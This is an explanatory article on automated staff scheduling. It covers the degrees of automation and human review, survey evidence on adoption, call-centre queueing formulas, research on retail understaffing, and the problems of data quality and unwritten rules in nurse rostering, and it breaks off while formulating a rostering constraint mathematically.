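# Automated scheduling and staffing: what algorithms can do, why adoption has been slow, and what human oversight adds

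## What scheduling software decides, and how much of it is automatic today

Automated scheduling is the use of software to plan who works when. Hospitals, shops, airlines, call centres and factories need such plans because demand for their work rises and falls, while each employee can work only certain hours. The plan is called a schedule or, especially in hospitals, a roster, and it often also states what each person will work on. Staffing is the related question of how many people, with which skills, the employer needs. Many employers buy commercial systems, called workforce management software, that combine forecasting, scheduling and the recording of hours.

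Making a schedule involves five decisions: forecasting demand, setting the staffing requirement, building the shifts, assigning people to them, and revising the schedule when events disrupt it. An employer can automate any one of these and leave the others to people.

### One ward's week

In an imaginary hospital, the operating theatres run from Monday to Friday. The surgical ward's nurse manager uses patient numbers from past weeks and the list of booked operations to forecast 24 patients on each weekday and 16 on each weekend day.

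A staffing rule converts the number of patients into the number of nurses needed. Suppose the ward needs one nurse for every four patients in the morning and afternoon, and one for every eight at night. A weekday then takes six nurses in the morning, six in the afternoon and three at night, and a weekend day takes four, four and two. These figures are the staffing requirement, the number of people with a given skill the ward needs in each period. A fuller version would add that one nurse on every shift must be able to take charge.

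Shifts are blocks of working time with a start, an end and breaks. Wards tend to keep the same shifts for years, for example 7:00 to 15:30, 13:00 to 21:30 and 21:00 to 7:30, with overlaps so that nurses can hand over their patients. The ward needs to fill 15 shifts on each weekday and 10 on each weekend day, or 95 a week. If a full-time nurse works five shifts a week, that takes 19 full-time nurses, before allowing for leave or illness. In a shop or call centre, the software may instead create new shifts every week, some four hours long and some nine, to match demand.

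The next step is to assign the 95 shifts. An assignment is the decision that a named person takes a given shift, project or task, and the manager has perhaps 30 people to choose from, many of them part-time. A hard constraint is a rule that a schedule may not break. For example, if the law requires eleven hours of rest, a nurse who finishes at 21:30 cannot start at 7:00 the next morning. A soft constraint is a wish that the schedule may break at a stated penalty, such as a nurse's preference for Fridays off. For a computer to compare schedules, someone has to combine the penalties, often together with wage costs, into a formula that scores each schedule, called the objective function. A solver is a program that searches for the best-scoring schedule among those that meet every hard constraint. If a lost Friday carries a penalty of 5 points and a third working weekend in a row carries 20,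 and only one can be avoided, the best schedule will have the nurse work the Friday, even if the nurse would rather work the weekend.

When a nurse calls in sick on Wednesday, the manager can repair the schedule by calling a part-timer, moving someone from another shift or paying an agency. Each choice affects later shifts, because whoever covers Wednesday night cannot work on Thursday morning. The manager may also know facts that aren't in the system, which researchers call private information. For example, one nurse may be looking after a dying parent and would agree to the shift but shouldn't work it. Some employers routinely change shifts at short notice to follow demand, a practice called just-in-time scheduling, which makes repairs much of the job.

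In practice, wards follow these steps less neatly. *Nurse rostering* (2024), an article in BMC Nursing, is based on interviews conducted between February and June 2023 with 24 people responsible for nurses' rosters at three hospital sites in Victoria, Australia. None had received any training from their employer in building a safe roster. They had learnt from whoever did the job before them, mostly about colleagues' likes, dislikes and standing arrangements. Almost all had about one day a month for the task. One said it took at least three days, some of them spent working at home or on days off.

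The most common method was self-rostering, in which nurses request the shifts they want. Roster makers granted between half and nearly all of the requests, so nurses did a good part of the assigning. Some interviewees valued the control it gave staff. Others saw no alternative, because nurses who did not get the shifts they requested would call in sick, and several mentioned the competition to recruit and keep nurses. Rosters often followed nurses' preferences rather than advice on fatigue. Sleep research supports rotating forwards, from mornings to afternoons to nights, but many nurses like to start a run of shifts with a late one and end with an early one, which gives them more time off between runs. One manager had tried to change the pattern and found that staff "just swap anyway".

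A hospital can own a scheduling system and still have people make nearly every decision in the schedule. One unit manager built the roster in Excel and then retyped it into Kronos, a workforce management system that did not show where a shift was short of people. Another complained of having to finish rosters six to eight weeks ahead, before staff knew which days off they would want, so they had to swap shifts afterward. Both managers were among 24 volunteers in one Australian state, so their accounts cannot show how common any of this is.

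### Four degrees of automation

The least automatic software only records the roster, leave and hours worked, and a person decides who works when. The manager who worked in Excel used Kronos roughly this way.

At the second degree, the software uses a solver to propose a roster, which takes effect only once a manager approves it. At the third, the proposed roster takes effect unless someone changes it. For example, if the draft goes out to staff on Friday at noon, a manager who was too busy to look at it has in effect accepted it. At the fourth, the software enforces its decision, and neither the manager nor the worker can change it within the system.

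The last three can all use the same solver. They differ in who has to act for the schedule to take effect, or to stop it, and an employer can move from one to the next by changing a setting. The degree of automation can also vary between steps. A shop might use the software's sales forecast unless someone changes it, have managers approve the shifts, and handle repairs to the schedule in a group chat.

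The European Parliament's research service, EPRS, uses a coarser scale with three levels: assisted, augmented and automated management. Its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) illustrates the middle level with a scheduling tool whose proposed shifts a manager reviews and approves before they become final. The scale has no separate level for proposals that take effect unless the manager objects, although a busy manager may treat the two arrangements very differently.

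People in the field say a human is in the loop when a person approves a decision, or can change it, before it takes effect. The phrase therefore covers a manager who never opens the draft schedule as well as one who studies every draft. An override is a change a person makes to the algorithm's proposal. Reviewers can err through algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than people, especially after seeing it make a mistake. The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

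None of the four degrees requires artificial intelligence. A fixed rule such as "offer the open shift to whoever has the fewest hours this month" can run without human involvement. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, separates rule-based systems like this from systems that learn patterns from data. Rule-based systems are easier to audit because anyone with access can trace which rule produced which result.

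The mathematics of staff scheduling is older than nearly all of the software that uses it. In 1954 Leslie Edie of the Port of New York Authority published a study of how many toll booths to staff and when, and staff scheduling has been a standard problem in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run operations, ever since. Airlines were among the first to rely heavily on these methods, because crews are one of their largest costs. Call centres followed, using forecasts of calls for each short interval of the day, and vendors then sold similar tools to shops, hospitals and warehouses. Most of these products use only a fraction of the published methods. The newest tools are language-model agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and can operate other software. A manager can type "find someone for Wednesday night" instead of working through the roster.

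### How common automatic scheduling is

Most of the figures come from research on the wider subject of algorithmic management, the use of software to do some or all of what managers traditionally did, including instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. Five surveys from 2024 and early 2025 cover schedules in some form. Their headline figures for Europe range from 14.5% to 79%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and in who was asked.

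The most direct question about automatic scheduling is in AIM-WORK, a telephone survey of 70,316 working-age people across the 27 EU countries, carried out for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* that 24% of workers have their rosters or shift hours "automatically allocated" through a device such as a computer, phone or app. The share is 32% in Spain, 30% in Ireland and Sweden, 23% in Germany and 10% in Greece and Bulgaria. It varies even more between jobs. It is 54% among people who make consumer electronics, 41% among locomotive drivers and 11% among people who sell motor fuel, although each of these groups has fewer than 100 respondents. In a 2022 pilot survey in Germany and Spain, the shares were just over 10% and almost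 20%, respectively. This suggests fast growth, but the comparison calls for some caution because the pilot was exploratory.

The 24% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many workers have schedules decided by software. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues describe the practices they measured as work done by automatic systems with little or no human input, but the printed question on rosters does not include those words. A nurse whose manager makes the roster by hand and publishes it in an app could reasonably answer yes. Another nurse might answer no because she saw only her manager's name on the roster, even though the manager had signed off a solver's draft without reading it.

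The other four surveys combine scheduling with other practices. The table lists the wording that covers schedules, as Riso and colleagues report it, next to the published shares.

| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-WORK, 2024–25 | 70,316 people, 27 EU countries | Rosters or shift hours "automatically allocated" through a device | 24% of workers, for schedules alone |
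| European Working Conditions Survey, 2024 | 36,644 workers, 34 European countries | To what extent "a computer programme" schedules work, allocates tasks or monitors performance | 42.3% of EU workers, for algorithmic management as a whole |
| Special Eurobarometer 554, 2024 | 26,415 people, 27 EU countries | Whether digital technologies, "including AI", had ever managed work schedules, among other activities, in a current or previous workplace | 51.3% of EU workers, for algorithmic management as a whole |
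| ESENER, 2024 | Over 41,000 workplaces, EU and three other countries | Machines or computers "automatically allocating tasks, working time or shifts"; a second question on monitoring | 14.5% of EU workplaces, for algorithmic management as a whole |
| OECD employer survey, 2024 | 6,047 managers, six countries | Whether the firm provides software that partly or fully automates the allocation of schedules, among 15 uses | 69% of firms in four EU countries, for any tool that instructs workers |

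The last two rows both describe employers, but their figures differ widely. In Germany, 16.5% of companies use algorithmic management according to ESENER, a survey by the EU's workplace safety agency, and 78% do according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). EPRS attributes the difference mainly to the OECD's broader question. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, published in 2025, counted software that automated a managerial task even in part, with or without artificial intelligence, so a program that drafts a roster for a manager to rewrite would qualify. ESENER's question refers to allocation by the machine itself.

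The OECD figure is thus closer to a measure of ownership. It is also an upper limit on the share of firms with scheduling tools, because the 69% includes firms whose software only allocates activities, assigns clients or gives instructions for a task. The corresponding shares are 90% in the United States and 25% in Japan. However, the OECD's interviewers asked first whether the firm provided each tool, and then whether the manager had personally used it in the past month.

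Neither employer survey's results can be converted into a share of workers. A firm may use a scheduling system in its warehouse but not in its offices, and large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to have one. In ESENER, 28% of large companies use algorithmic management, against 13% of the smallest. The worker surveys also give conflicting results. Denmark has the highest share in the European Working Conditions Survey, 70.1%, but a below-average 47% in the Eurobarometer. This suggests that people interpret the questions differently depending on the country or the wording.

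None of the questions in the table establishes whether a manager reviewed the schedule before it took effect, so the surveys do not show how many workplaces fall into each of the four degrees. EPRS judges that many of the systems now in use assist decisions or handle situations with preset parameters, rather than deciding alone. The closest measure of enforcement is another AIM-WORK question, on whether a worker's shifts could be cancelled or suspended automatically after a low performance score. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report that 7% of workers overall said yes, compared with 16% in Spain and 1% in Finland.

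Language models have entered scheduling differently, through tools that workers pick up themselves. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 30% of EU workers use AI for their job. Of these, 24% use it for planning and scheduling, which is roughly one in fourteen of all EU workers. The question did not separate a manager's staff roster from a person's own calendar, so the number who build rosters this way must be smaller.

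## Estimating how many people are needed

The simplest demand forecasts are averages of past demand. Suppose a call centre has received about 1,000 calls on each recent Monday, a tenth of them between 10:00 and 11:00. The forecast for that hour next Monday is 100 calls, which a planner may raise if the company is about to send out bills or lower if the day is a holiday. A shop can do the same with its sales. A hospital needs an extra step, because a patient who arrives on Monday may still be there on Thursday. It starts with the number of patients already on the ward, adds expected admissions and subtracts expected discharges. Booked operations are known in advance, so most of the uncertainty comes from emergencies and from how long people stay.

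Large companies often use little more than this. For *The Future of Retail Grocery Store Labor*, Fisher and Gallino (2022) interviewed executives at 15 retailers, mostly grocers, in North and South America, Europe and Australia. Most of the retailers forecast each day's work from the average for that day of the week, adjusted for special events. Fisher and Gallino describe these retailers as outstanding in size and practices, so the typical grocer probably does no better.

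Short periods are harder to forecast than long ones. If customers call independently of one another, chance alone will typically move a day's total of 1,000 calls by about 32, or 3%, and an hour's total of 100 by about 10, or 10%. No forecasting model can remove this variation, so the staffing requirement has to allow for it.

### Dividing the work by output per person

The simplest way to turn a forecast into a staffing requirement is to divide the amount of work by what one person can do. The surgical ward does this with its rule of one nurse for every four patients. One of the grocers assumed that a cashier scans 25 items a minute, or 1,500 an hour. If it expected to sell 6,000 items between 17:00 and 18:00, it would need four cashiers.

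Two or three of the retailers used an even simpler ratio and gave every store the same percentage of its forecast sales to spend on wages. But sales are a poor measure of work. A store that sells 100 bottles of wine at 20 dollars takes in twice as much as one that sells 100 bottles at 10 dollars, but its staff have the same number of bottles to shelve and scan. Most of the other retailers therefore estimated the hours for each activity, using time standards like those in car factories. One had 2,500 such standards, set by filming and timing tasks such as baking a cake.

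More detail did not always improve the estimates. One retailer cut its time standards from 400 to 100. It had been adding up the seconds for fetching bread, meat and cheese, but found it more accurate to time people making whole sandwiches. Another retailer forecast labour only for checkout, shelf restocking and shelf tidying, which made up 60% of the total, and assumed that all other work would rise and fall with them. Fisher and Gallino found the retailer's argument for this convincing.

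At some retailers, the finance department then cut the calculated labour budget by a flat percentage, which one retailer's department called a "productivity initiative". The workload did not fall by the same percentage, so stores skipped jobs such as cleaning.

### Allowing for queues

A ratio works well for restocking shelves, which staff can do at any time of day, but badly for answering calls, because callers arrive at random and won't wait long. In the Monday example, 100 calls of six minutes each make 600 minutes of work in an hour, enough to keep ten people busy without a pause. Engineers call this a load of 10 erlangs, after Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company. The ratio method gives ten agents, but they could keep up only if a new call came in the moment each agent finished the last one. When calls arrive at random, agents lose time in quiet minutes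 and can never make it up, so the queue tends to keep growing.

Erlang published a formula in 1917, now called Erlang C, for the probability that a caller has to wait at all. With *A* for the load in erlangs and *N* for the number of agents, which must be larger than *A*, it is

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\dfrac{A^k}{k!} + \dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

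Call centres usually set a target for the share of calls they answer within a certain time, for example 80% within 20 seconds. If *t* is that time and *h* is the average length of a call, the share is

$$\text{share answered within } t = 1 - P_{\text{wait}}\, e^{-(N-A)\,t/h}$$

With a load of 10 erlangs and twelve agents, the first formula gives a 45% chance of waiting. In the second, *t* is 20 seconds and *h* is 360, so the exponential term is about 0.89. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.89 gives 0.40, so 40% of callers wait longer than 20 seconds and the agents answer the other 60% within 20 seconds. The table gives the results for twelve to fifteen agents, and for a load one erlang higher.

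| Agents | Answered within 20 seconds, load of 10 erlangs | Answered within 20 seconds, load of 11 erlangs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 34% |
| 13 | 76% | 58% |
| 14 | 86% | 74% |
| 15 | 92% | 85% |

A centre with a target of 80% would schedule 14 agents for the forecast load. If the true load is 11, because the forecast was 10% too low or calls ran 36 seconds longer than expected, those 14 agents answer only 74% of calls in time and the average wait rises from 16 seconds to 36. That is slightly worse than losing one agent at the original load. The scheduling software takes the 14 as given, so even if it finds the cheapest legal schedule that puts exactly 14 people on the phones in that hour, about a quarter of callers will still wait too long. A modest forecast error can therefore matter more than a good deal of later optimisation. The error is also hard to notice, because an hour with 110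 calls is normal even when the true average is 100.

Busy centres need proportionally less slack. A common rule of thumb, called square-root staffing, adds spare agents in proportion to the square root of the load. If a load of 10 needs four spare agents, a load of 100 needs about 13, rather than 40. This is one reason companies merge small call centres or connect them to share one queue.

Erlang C is exact only if calls arrive at random around a steady average, their lengths follow a particular statistical distribution, every agent can take every call, and callers never hang up while waiting. Some callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else, so the formula tends to overstate waiting times when a centre is very busy. A later version, Erlang A, accounts for callers who give up. The calculated number includes only agents at their desks, so planners must also allow for time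 away from the phones. If breaks, training and illness take up 30% of paid time, fourteen agents on the phones require twenty on the payroll for that hour.

### Why call centres automated early

Call centres had better data than most employers even before they bought scheduling software. Their telephone switches recorded when each call arrived, how long it lasted and whether the caller hung up before anyone answered. Planners could therefore count the customers they had failed to serve, which shops cannot do from till records.

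Managers had also already agreed on what counted as enough staff, and a target such as answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds could be entered directly into the formula. Where agents had the same training, the software only had to schedule the right number of them, and it mattered little which ones. Planning became more complicated once centres divided agents by language or product. A Spanish-speaking agent might then take both Spanish and English calls, while others took only English calls. Erlang C assumes that every agent can take every call, so planners turned to simulation.

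Most shops had neither the data to estimate how many staff they needed nor an agreed target. Tills record only purchases, so a customer who leaves because nobody was free to help does not appear in the sales history. A forecast based on past sales is therefore too low for hours when the store was short of staff, and a manager who follows it will understaff those hours again.

### What wrong staffing levels cost stores

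Door counters let researchers measure this problem. Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan's *Estimating the impact of understaffing on sales and profitability in retail stores* uses a year of hourly records from 41 stores of a women's clothing chain in the United States. The chain's central software forecast each day's sales and customer traffic, and store managers decided how many hours of labour to use. Their bonuses depended on store profit, which gave them a strong reason to keep the wage bill down.

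To judge when a store was understaffed, the researchers first modeled how its managers usually matched staff to traffic, by fitting a version of the square-root rule to the store's records. They then compared the rule's predictions with the actual staff in later hours. On weekdays, the stores had too few people in 40% of hours, by an average of 2.1 people, or a third of the predicted staff. They had too many in another 40%, by an average of one person. The shortages were concentrated in a three-hour daily peak that brought in almost 60% of customers. All 41 stores were systematically understaffed during this peak, in 65% of peak hours on average.

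During peak hours, 14.3% of visitors bought something, compared with 16.5% at other times, and the peak-hour share was lower when the store was understaffed. Mani and colleagues estimate that removing the peak-hour staff shortages would have raised sales in those hours by 8.56% and profit, after paying for the extra staff, by 7.02%.

The first benchmark came from managers' own habits, so it could be wrong if those habits were wrong. The researchers therefore tried a second, which assumed that managers chose the right total for each day and calculated the most profitable way to spread it over the hours. By this benchmark, staffing was below the most profitable level in 68% of peak hours, so the finding does not depend on the first method. The estimated gains in sales and profit are less certain because no store added staff to test them. They come from a model of how sales respond to labour,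 which did not include data on promotions or stock.

The 7.02% gain also requires managers to know the traffic in advance and change staffing every hour. With a forecast made one week ahead, the gain falls to 4.46%. With perfect knowledge of traffic but shifts of at least two hours, it falls to 3.5%, and with four-hour shifts to 0.76%. A store gains very little if it has to pay someone for four hours to cover a three-hour peak. If the stores had four-hour minimum shifts, as many retailers do, the managers' mistake was smaller than it appears from the 7.02% figure.

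In the clothing stores, the rule on shift length cost more than the error in a week-ahead forecast, which qualifies the lesson from the call centre example. Each also increases the cost of the other. In a simulation, doubling the forecast error from 10% to 20% cost an additional 2.5% of profit with two-hour shifts and 6.1% with four-hour shifts, because a store with long shifts has fewer ways to correct for a wrong forecast. Shorter shifts would help the store, but they can harm workers, who may travel to work for two hours' pay.

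A retailer can also test staffing levels by changing them, as Fisher, Gallino and Netessine (2021) did for *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*. Historical data alone are misleading because managers schedule more people for days when they expect more customers, so sales and staffing rise together even if the extra people sell nothing. The study instead used random differences between planned and actual staffing. If a store planned for eight people and one overslept, its sales that day help show what the eighth person is worth. This method fails if the cause of the gap, such as a snowstorm, also affects customers.

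Researchers estimated the effect of staffing on revenue separately for each store, checked the estimates by changing staffing in a few test stores, and then applied the method across a large specialty retailer. Over six months in 168 stores, revenue rose by 4.5%, and annual profit rose by nearly $7.4 million. This is stronger evidence than the clothing-store estimates because the retailer actually changed its staffing, although it is a single company. The value of extra labour varied widely and was highest in stores with high potential demand, nearby competitors and experienced managers. Setting every store's labour budget at the same percentage of sales therefore puts some of the labour in the wrong stores.

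### What newer forecasting models improve

In retail scheduling, both hourly demand and the number of employees who will turn up on time are hard to predict, according to *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement by operations researchers and practitioners (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Two of its contributors, Ananth Raman of Harvard and Caleb Kwon of the University of Texas at Austin, also reviewed the field in a 2025 book chapter, *Retail labor scheduling and the potential role of AI*.

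According to Cohen and colleagues, AI can substantially improve the numbers that go into the solver, and many workforce management systems now use machine learning in their forecasts. These models can combine hundreds of variables, including promotions, weather and the season, and firms can retrain them often. Some tools also predict absence and lateness from attendance records, where those records are accurate. Even if each of the fourteen agents has only a 5% chance of being absent, there is about an even chance that at least one will be missing.

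It is less clear how much more accurate the new demand forecasts are. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which machine learning did not consistently beat classical statistical methods. That comparison came before pretrained forecasting models such as Google's TimesFM, released in 2024, which can forecast a series they were not trained on. These models should help most with new stores and products, which have little history to average.

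Some causes of demand can be predicted only after the schedule is published. A model may capture exactly how rain affects demand at a garden centre, but nobody can say three weeks ahead whether a particular Saturday will be wet. In the clothing stores, the staff shortage caused by forecast error grew from 5.4% of the predicted staff with a one-week forecast to 17.8% with a three-week forecast.

Models also miss events with no precedent in their data. When online grocery orders surged in March 2020, stores needed far more people to collect goods from the shelves than anyone could have predicted from past sales. Smaller surprises, such as a rival's sudden closure or a coach party, also make a single store's forecast wrong, but a manager who hears of one in time can correct it.

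Some retailers plan for forecast errors instead. Fisher and Gallino describe one that schedules enough people for the high end of its traffic forecast. A few hours into the day, the weather is known and the forecast is much better. If too many people are working, the retailer texts them all an offer to go home early, and enough have always accepted. Other retailers keep the number of staff fairly level and train people for several jobs, so they can work at the checkouts when the store is busy and restock shelves when it is quiet.

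## Recording the rules, skills and availability a schedule depends on

A planner with a good forecast can work out how many people each shift needs. To assign specific employees, the software also needs several facts about each one, which most employers keep in different places. The table shows six of these facts for one nurse on the imaginary surgical ward.

| What the software needs | Where employers usually keep it | How it becomes wrong | What happens in the roster |
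|---|---|---|---|
| Contract hours | Payroll or personnel system | She goes from five shifts a week to four, and only payroll hears of it | She gets a fifth shift, which costs overtime or needs someone else to cover it |
| Availability | A form, an app or old emails | Her evening course moves from Tuesday to Thursday | She has a late shift on Thursday and looks for a swap |
| Leave | Leave-request system | Her manager agrees to a week off in the corridor | She has shifts during her holiday |
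| Qualifications | Training records | A certificate expires, or nobody enters a course she has passed | A shift has nobody qualified to take charge, or the same few colleagues always do it |
| Rest since the last shift | Time clock | She swaps a shift in the group chat | Her rest looks legal on the screen but is too short |
| Restrictions | Occupational health file, or the manager's memory | A ban on night work starts or ends | She gets nights she must not work, or colleagues go on covering nights she could do |

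The nurse spots some of these errors as soon as the manager publishes the roster, and objects. Others can last for years. If nobody enters the course she has passed, the software never proposes her to lead a shift, and she may not notice that she is missing out.

Entries can also be correct in each system and still not match. *AI Powered Analytics*, a page by Indeavor, which sells scheduling software to manufacturers, gives the example of a job called "Operator I" in one system and "Line Tech" in another. Unless someone has recorded that these are the same job, the software may treat a qualified worker as unqualified.

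### How small errors add up

Suppose a shift depends on all six entries and each is right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, all six entries are right for about 83% of shifts (0.97⁶). About eight shifts in a roster of fifty would then depend on at least one wrong entry, as would about sixteen of the 95 shifts in the surgical ward's week. If each entry were right 99% of the time, the ward would have only five or six such shifts.

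Errors may well cluster, because an employee whose availability is out of date may have an out-of-date contract too. The share of shifts affected would be 3% if all six entries were always wrong together, and 18% if two errors never fell on the same shift. Many of these shifts would still turn out fine, because an expired certificate, for example, does no harm on a shift that doesn't require it.

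However, errors in availability do the most damage on the shifts that are hardest to fill, because a solver chooses only from the people listed as available. If only three of the ward's 30 nurses can work on Christmas night and 3% of entries are wrong, the system will correctly list about 2.9 of those three as available and wrongly list about 0.8 of the other 27. More than a fifth of the nurses listed as available will therefore be unavailable. On an ordinary Tuesday morning, when 20 of the 30 can work, the same error rate makes only 1.5% of the listed nurses unavailable. The manager also has fewer people to call as replacements on Christmas night.

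The 97% is an assumption, and the true figure will vary by employer and entry. Kwon and Raman, who reviewed research on retail scheduling, address such errors with Moreno in a 2025 working paper on algorithmic labour scheduling, *The impact of input inaccuracy on leveraging AI tools*. According to *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, a page by the analytics company C5i, inaccurate data makes store managers spend unnecessary time correcting schedules.

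### Errors that suit someone

People sometimes have reasons to enter false information. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) discusses an imaginary employee, Brandon, whose employer lets an AI system assign shifts based on the hours people say they can work. Brandon might claim to be free only at peak times to improve his chances of getting more desirable shifts. The employer could have someone else enter his hours, but that person may not know when he can work.

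Managers can have similar motives. The time standards that retailers use to calculate their staffing requirement are "seldom right", according to O'Reilly's *AI for Labor Budgets and Scheduling*, and retailers rarely review them. The chapter describes operations leaders who announce a new process, lower the standards in a spreadsheet by, say, 10%, and claim the hours they cut as a success. The plan then allows 3.6 hours for a four-hour stock check, even if the new process saves no time. This is harder to spot than the finance departments' flat cuts to store budgets, because the total hours still look calculated.

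If a manager fixes Wednesday's schedule by phone and never enters the change, the system keeps the old schedule and may use it to calculate rest periods and make the next forecast. 4Spot Consulting's *How to Implement AI-Powered Workforce Scheduling* therefore advises employers not to start until they have twelve months of data on the shifts people actually worked.

Employees are often the first to know that a record is wrong, but may be unable to change it. Nearly all the warehouse workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) said that the system tracking their labour often failed to reflect what they did. They usually had to appeal to a manager, who decided whether the worker or the system was right, and some thought that staying on good terms with managers helped keep their records accurate. Those records concerned output, but a nurse whose clock-out time is wrong has much the same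 problem, since the software will count her rest from the wrong hour.

Someone also has to keep the legal rules up to date. Oregon and some American cities have predictive scheduling laws, which require employers to announce schedules in advance, typically by 14 days. Some of these laws penalise late changes. Most apply only to employers above a certain size, so a growing company can become subject to one without any change to its software. Paychex, which sells payroll and scheduling services, warns customers that such tools enforce only the rules they are configured with, and that employers must keep those rules current.

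Compliance requires more than an up-to-date rule. In *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025) draw on interviews with 38 people who enforce scheduling laws or have to comply with them, including regulators, lawyers, managers and workers, and separate three tasks: turning the law into precise rules, using the software, and enforcement. A program with the correct 14-day rule can still produce a false record if a manager agrees to a late change by phone and doesn't enter it.

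### Rules that nobody has written down

So far, the rules have been clear, even if the entries were wrong. Research on nurse scheduling generally assumes clear rules too, and a typical model of the nurse rostering problem begins with a list of hard and soft constraints. On a real ward, someone first has to find out what those constraints are.

In *The nurse rostering problem*, Drake (2014) compared the constraints in these models with practice on 28 wards in 14 hospitals. Over four years, Drake interviewed ward managers about the rules behind their rosters and senior nurses about staffing levels. Drake also analysed the rosters in HealthRoster, an electronic rostering system, to count unfilled shifts and the rules managers had broken.

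The rules were often informal and undocumented, and managers knew them without ever having stated them. This tacit knowledge makes it difficult to tell hard constraints from soft ones. A manager may say that nobody works more than three nights in a row, then allow a fourth for a nurse who wants it, or in a month when two colleagues are ill. Recording the stated rule as a hard constraint makes those rosters impossible, while recording it as soft requires a numerical penalty for breaking it, which the manager has never needed to set.

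Rostering could also be highly political. Drake uses two terms from management research to describe some wards: "information anarchy", where people manage their own information without a common policy, and "information feudalism", where the head of each unit controls its information and shares little with the rest of the organisation. A ward manager who alone knows the rules is hard to replace or overrule, and may have little reason to explain them to a software team.

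Drake concluded that hospitals should write clear roster policies covering staffing levels, the mix of skills, shift patterns and the rules for making the roster. Electronic rostering requires such a policy anyway, because the software can't work without explicit rules. By 2017 many of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service hospitals had published their policies, so Drake could examine what happened when hospitals tried to write the rules down.

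*e-Roster Policy* (Drake, 2017) analysed 46 policies, nearly all from the health service. No constraint appeared in all of them, and few appeared in many. The most common concerned breaks, shift requests, roster approval and the number of consecutive shifts, but even these varied considerably between trusts. All 46 policies promised fairness but none defined it, although 15 included some measure of it, such as the number of Christmas shifts each person worked. Twelve said that rosters should spread permanent staff proportionally across all shifts, but did not explain how.

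The policies were more exact about what senior management wanted to monitor. For instance, 24 included the percentage of additional duties as a measure, and 20 included the percentage of contracted hours that staff did not work. A hospital could therefore have precise figures on how well a ward used its staff but only vague guidance on how the ward should make its roster.

Some of the vagueness probably came from copying. Drake ran the policies through Turnitin, software that universities use to detect plagiarism, and found that twelve shared at least half their text with others in the sample. One trust's policy shared 65% of its text with another's. A policy assembled this way is unlikely to describe the habits of the wards it covers.

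But hospitals also have good reason to leave rules out of a hospital-wide policy, because wards differ. Forty of the policies referred to separate local policies for matters such as skill mix, holidays and flexible working. The one policy from outside Britain, from New South Wales in Australia, set no specific constraints and let managers develop their own. Published policies don't show how well the local ones cover what the hospital-wide ones leave out, or whether managers follow them.

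Someone still has to enter the rules into scheduling software. If a policy asks managers to avoid too many consecutive nights, that person has to choose a number, and may work in an office far from the ward. Once entered, the number looks as official as a legal limit. EverWorker's *Top Mistakes to Avoid When Implementing AI Scheduling in HR*, a vendor's guide, counts "unclear policies embedded as 'rules'" among the biggest risks of these projects.

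Drake also points out that recording a rule can shift power from ward managers to senior managers. While only the ward manager knows how to make the roster work, senior managers depend on that knowledge. Once part of that knowledge is in a system, senior managers may believe they have all of it and use the system mainly to check on the ward. Ward managers may then resist the software for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its rosters.

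### Knowledge that resists recording

An experienced manager may avoid putting two particular nurses on the same night shift, and a solver can easily follow a rule that keeps them apart. But the manager may also think the two work well enough together when a certain third colleague is there, so the rules would have to cover groups of three as well as pairs. Among 30 nurses there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. No manager could fill in a list that long, and most of its entries would occur to the manager only on seeing a draft roster that puts the wrong people together.

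A manager may keep two employees apart because of a complaint that one of them disputes. The manager can change that judgement after a good month, but recording even one such pair in a database can turn it into a lasting mark against someone, and a later manager may act on it without knowing what happened.

Informal promises are a harder case. A manager might persuade a nurse to work at Christmas by promising her Easter off. If the manager leaves in February, a written record is the nurse's only protection. But the record also lets colleagues ask for the same deal, and a manager who fills bad shifts through small favours may stop offering them. An employer can avoid part of this problem by recording only the approved Easter leave, not the bargain behind it.

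The same approach works for health. A solver can schedule around a nurse's restriction, such as no night shifts until 1 June, without a record of whether the reason is pregnancy, epilepsy or depression. European data protection law allows employers to process health information only under strict conditions. Occupational health staff can keep the diagnosis and send the scheduling system only the restriction and its end date. The end date matters because a restriction without one tends to remain in force until somebody questions it.

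Some facts are better left out of the scheduling system. A nurse with a dying parent may tell her manager in confidence so that she doesn't get a call about working Wednesday night. The manager can take this into account for a few weeks and then stop considering it. If the manager recorded it as a family responsibility, other people could see it, and software might later use it to judge how reliable she is.

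Such arrangements work only if managers and staff talk to each other, and automated scheduling can reduce how often they do. One worker in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, missed "the connections I had with managers" because there was now "so much less interaction". Workers also said that people generally presumed the AI's output was correct, and that managers' oversight reinforced this presumption in formal scheduling. A worker whose record contains an error then has fewer chances to mention it and a harder time convincing anyone. These workers' accounts don't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that an employer could lose a source of corrections just as it starts to depend more on its records.

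### Translating rules with language models

Once a planner can state a rule, someone has to turn it into mathematics. Schedulers often use a mixed-integer linear programme, a model made of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Take the rule that no nurse may work more than three nights in a row. Let $x_{i,d}$ be 1 if nurse $i$ works the night of day $d$, and 0 if not. The rule is then

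$$x_{i,d} + x_{i,d+1} + x_{i,d+2} + x_{i,d+3} \le 3 \quad \text{for every nurse } i \text{ and every day } d$$

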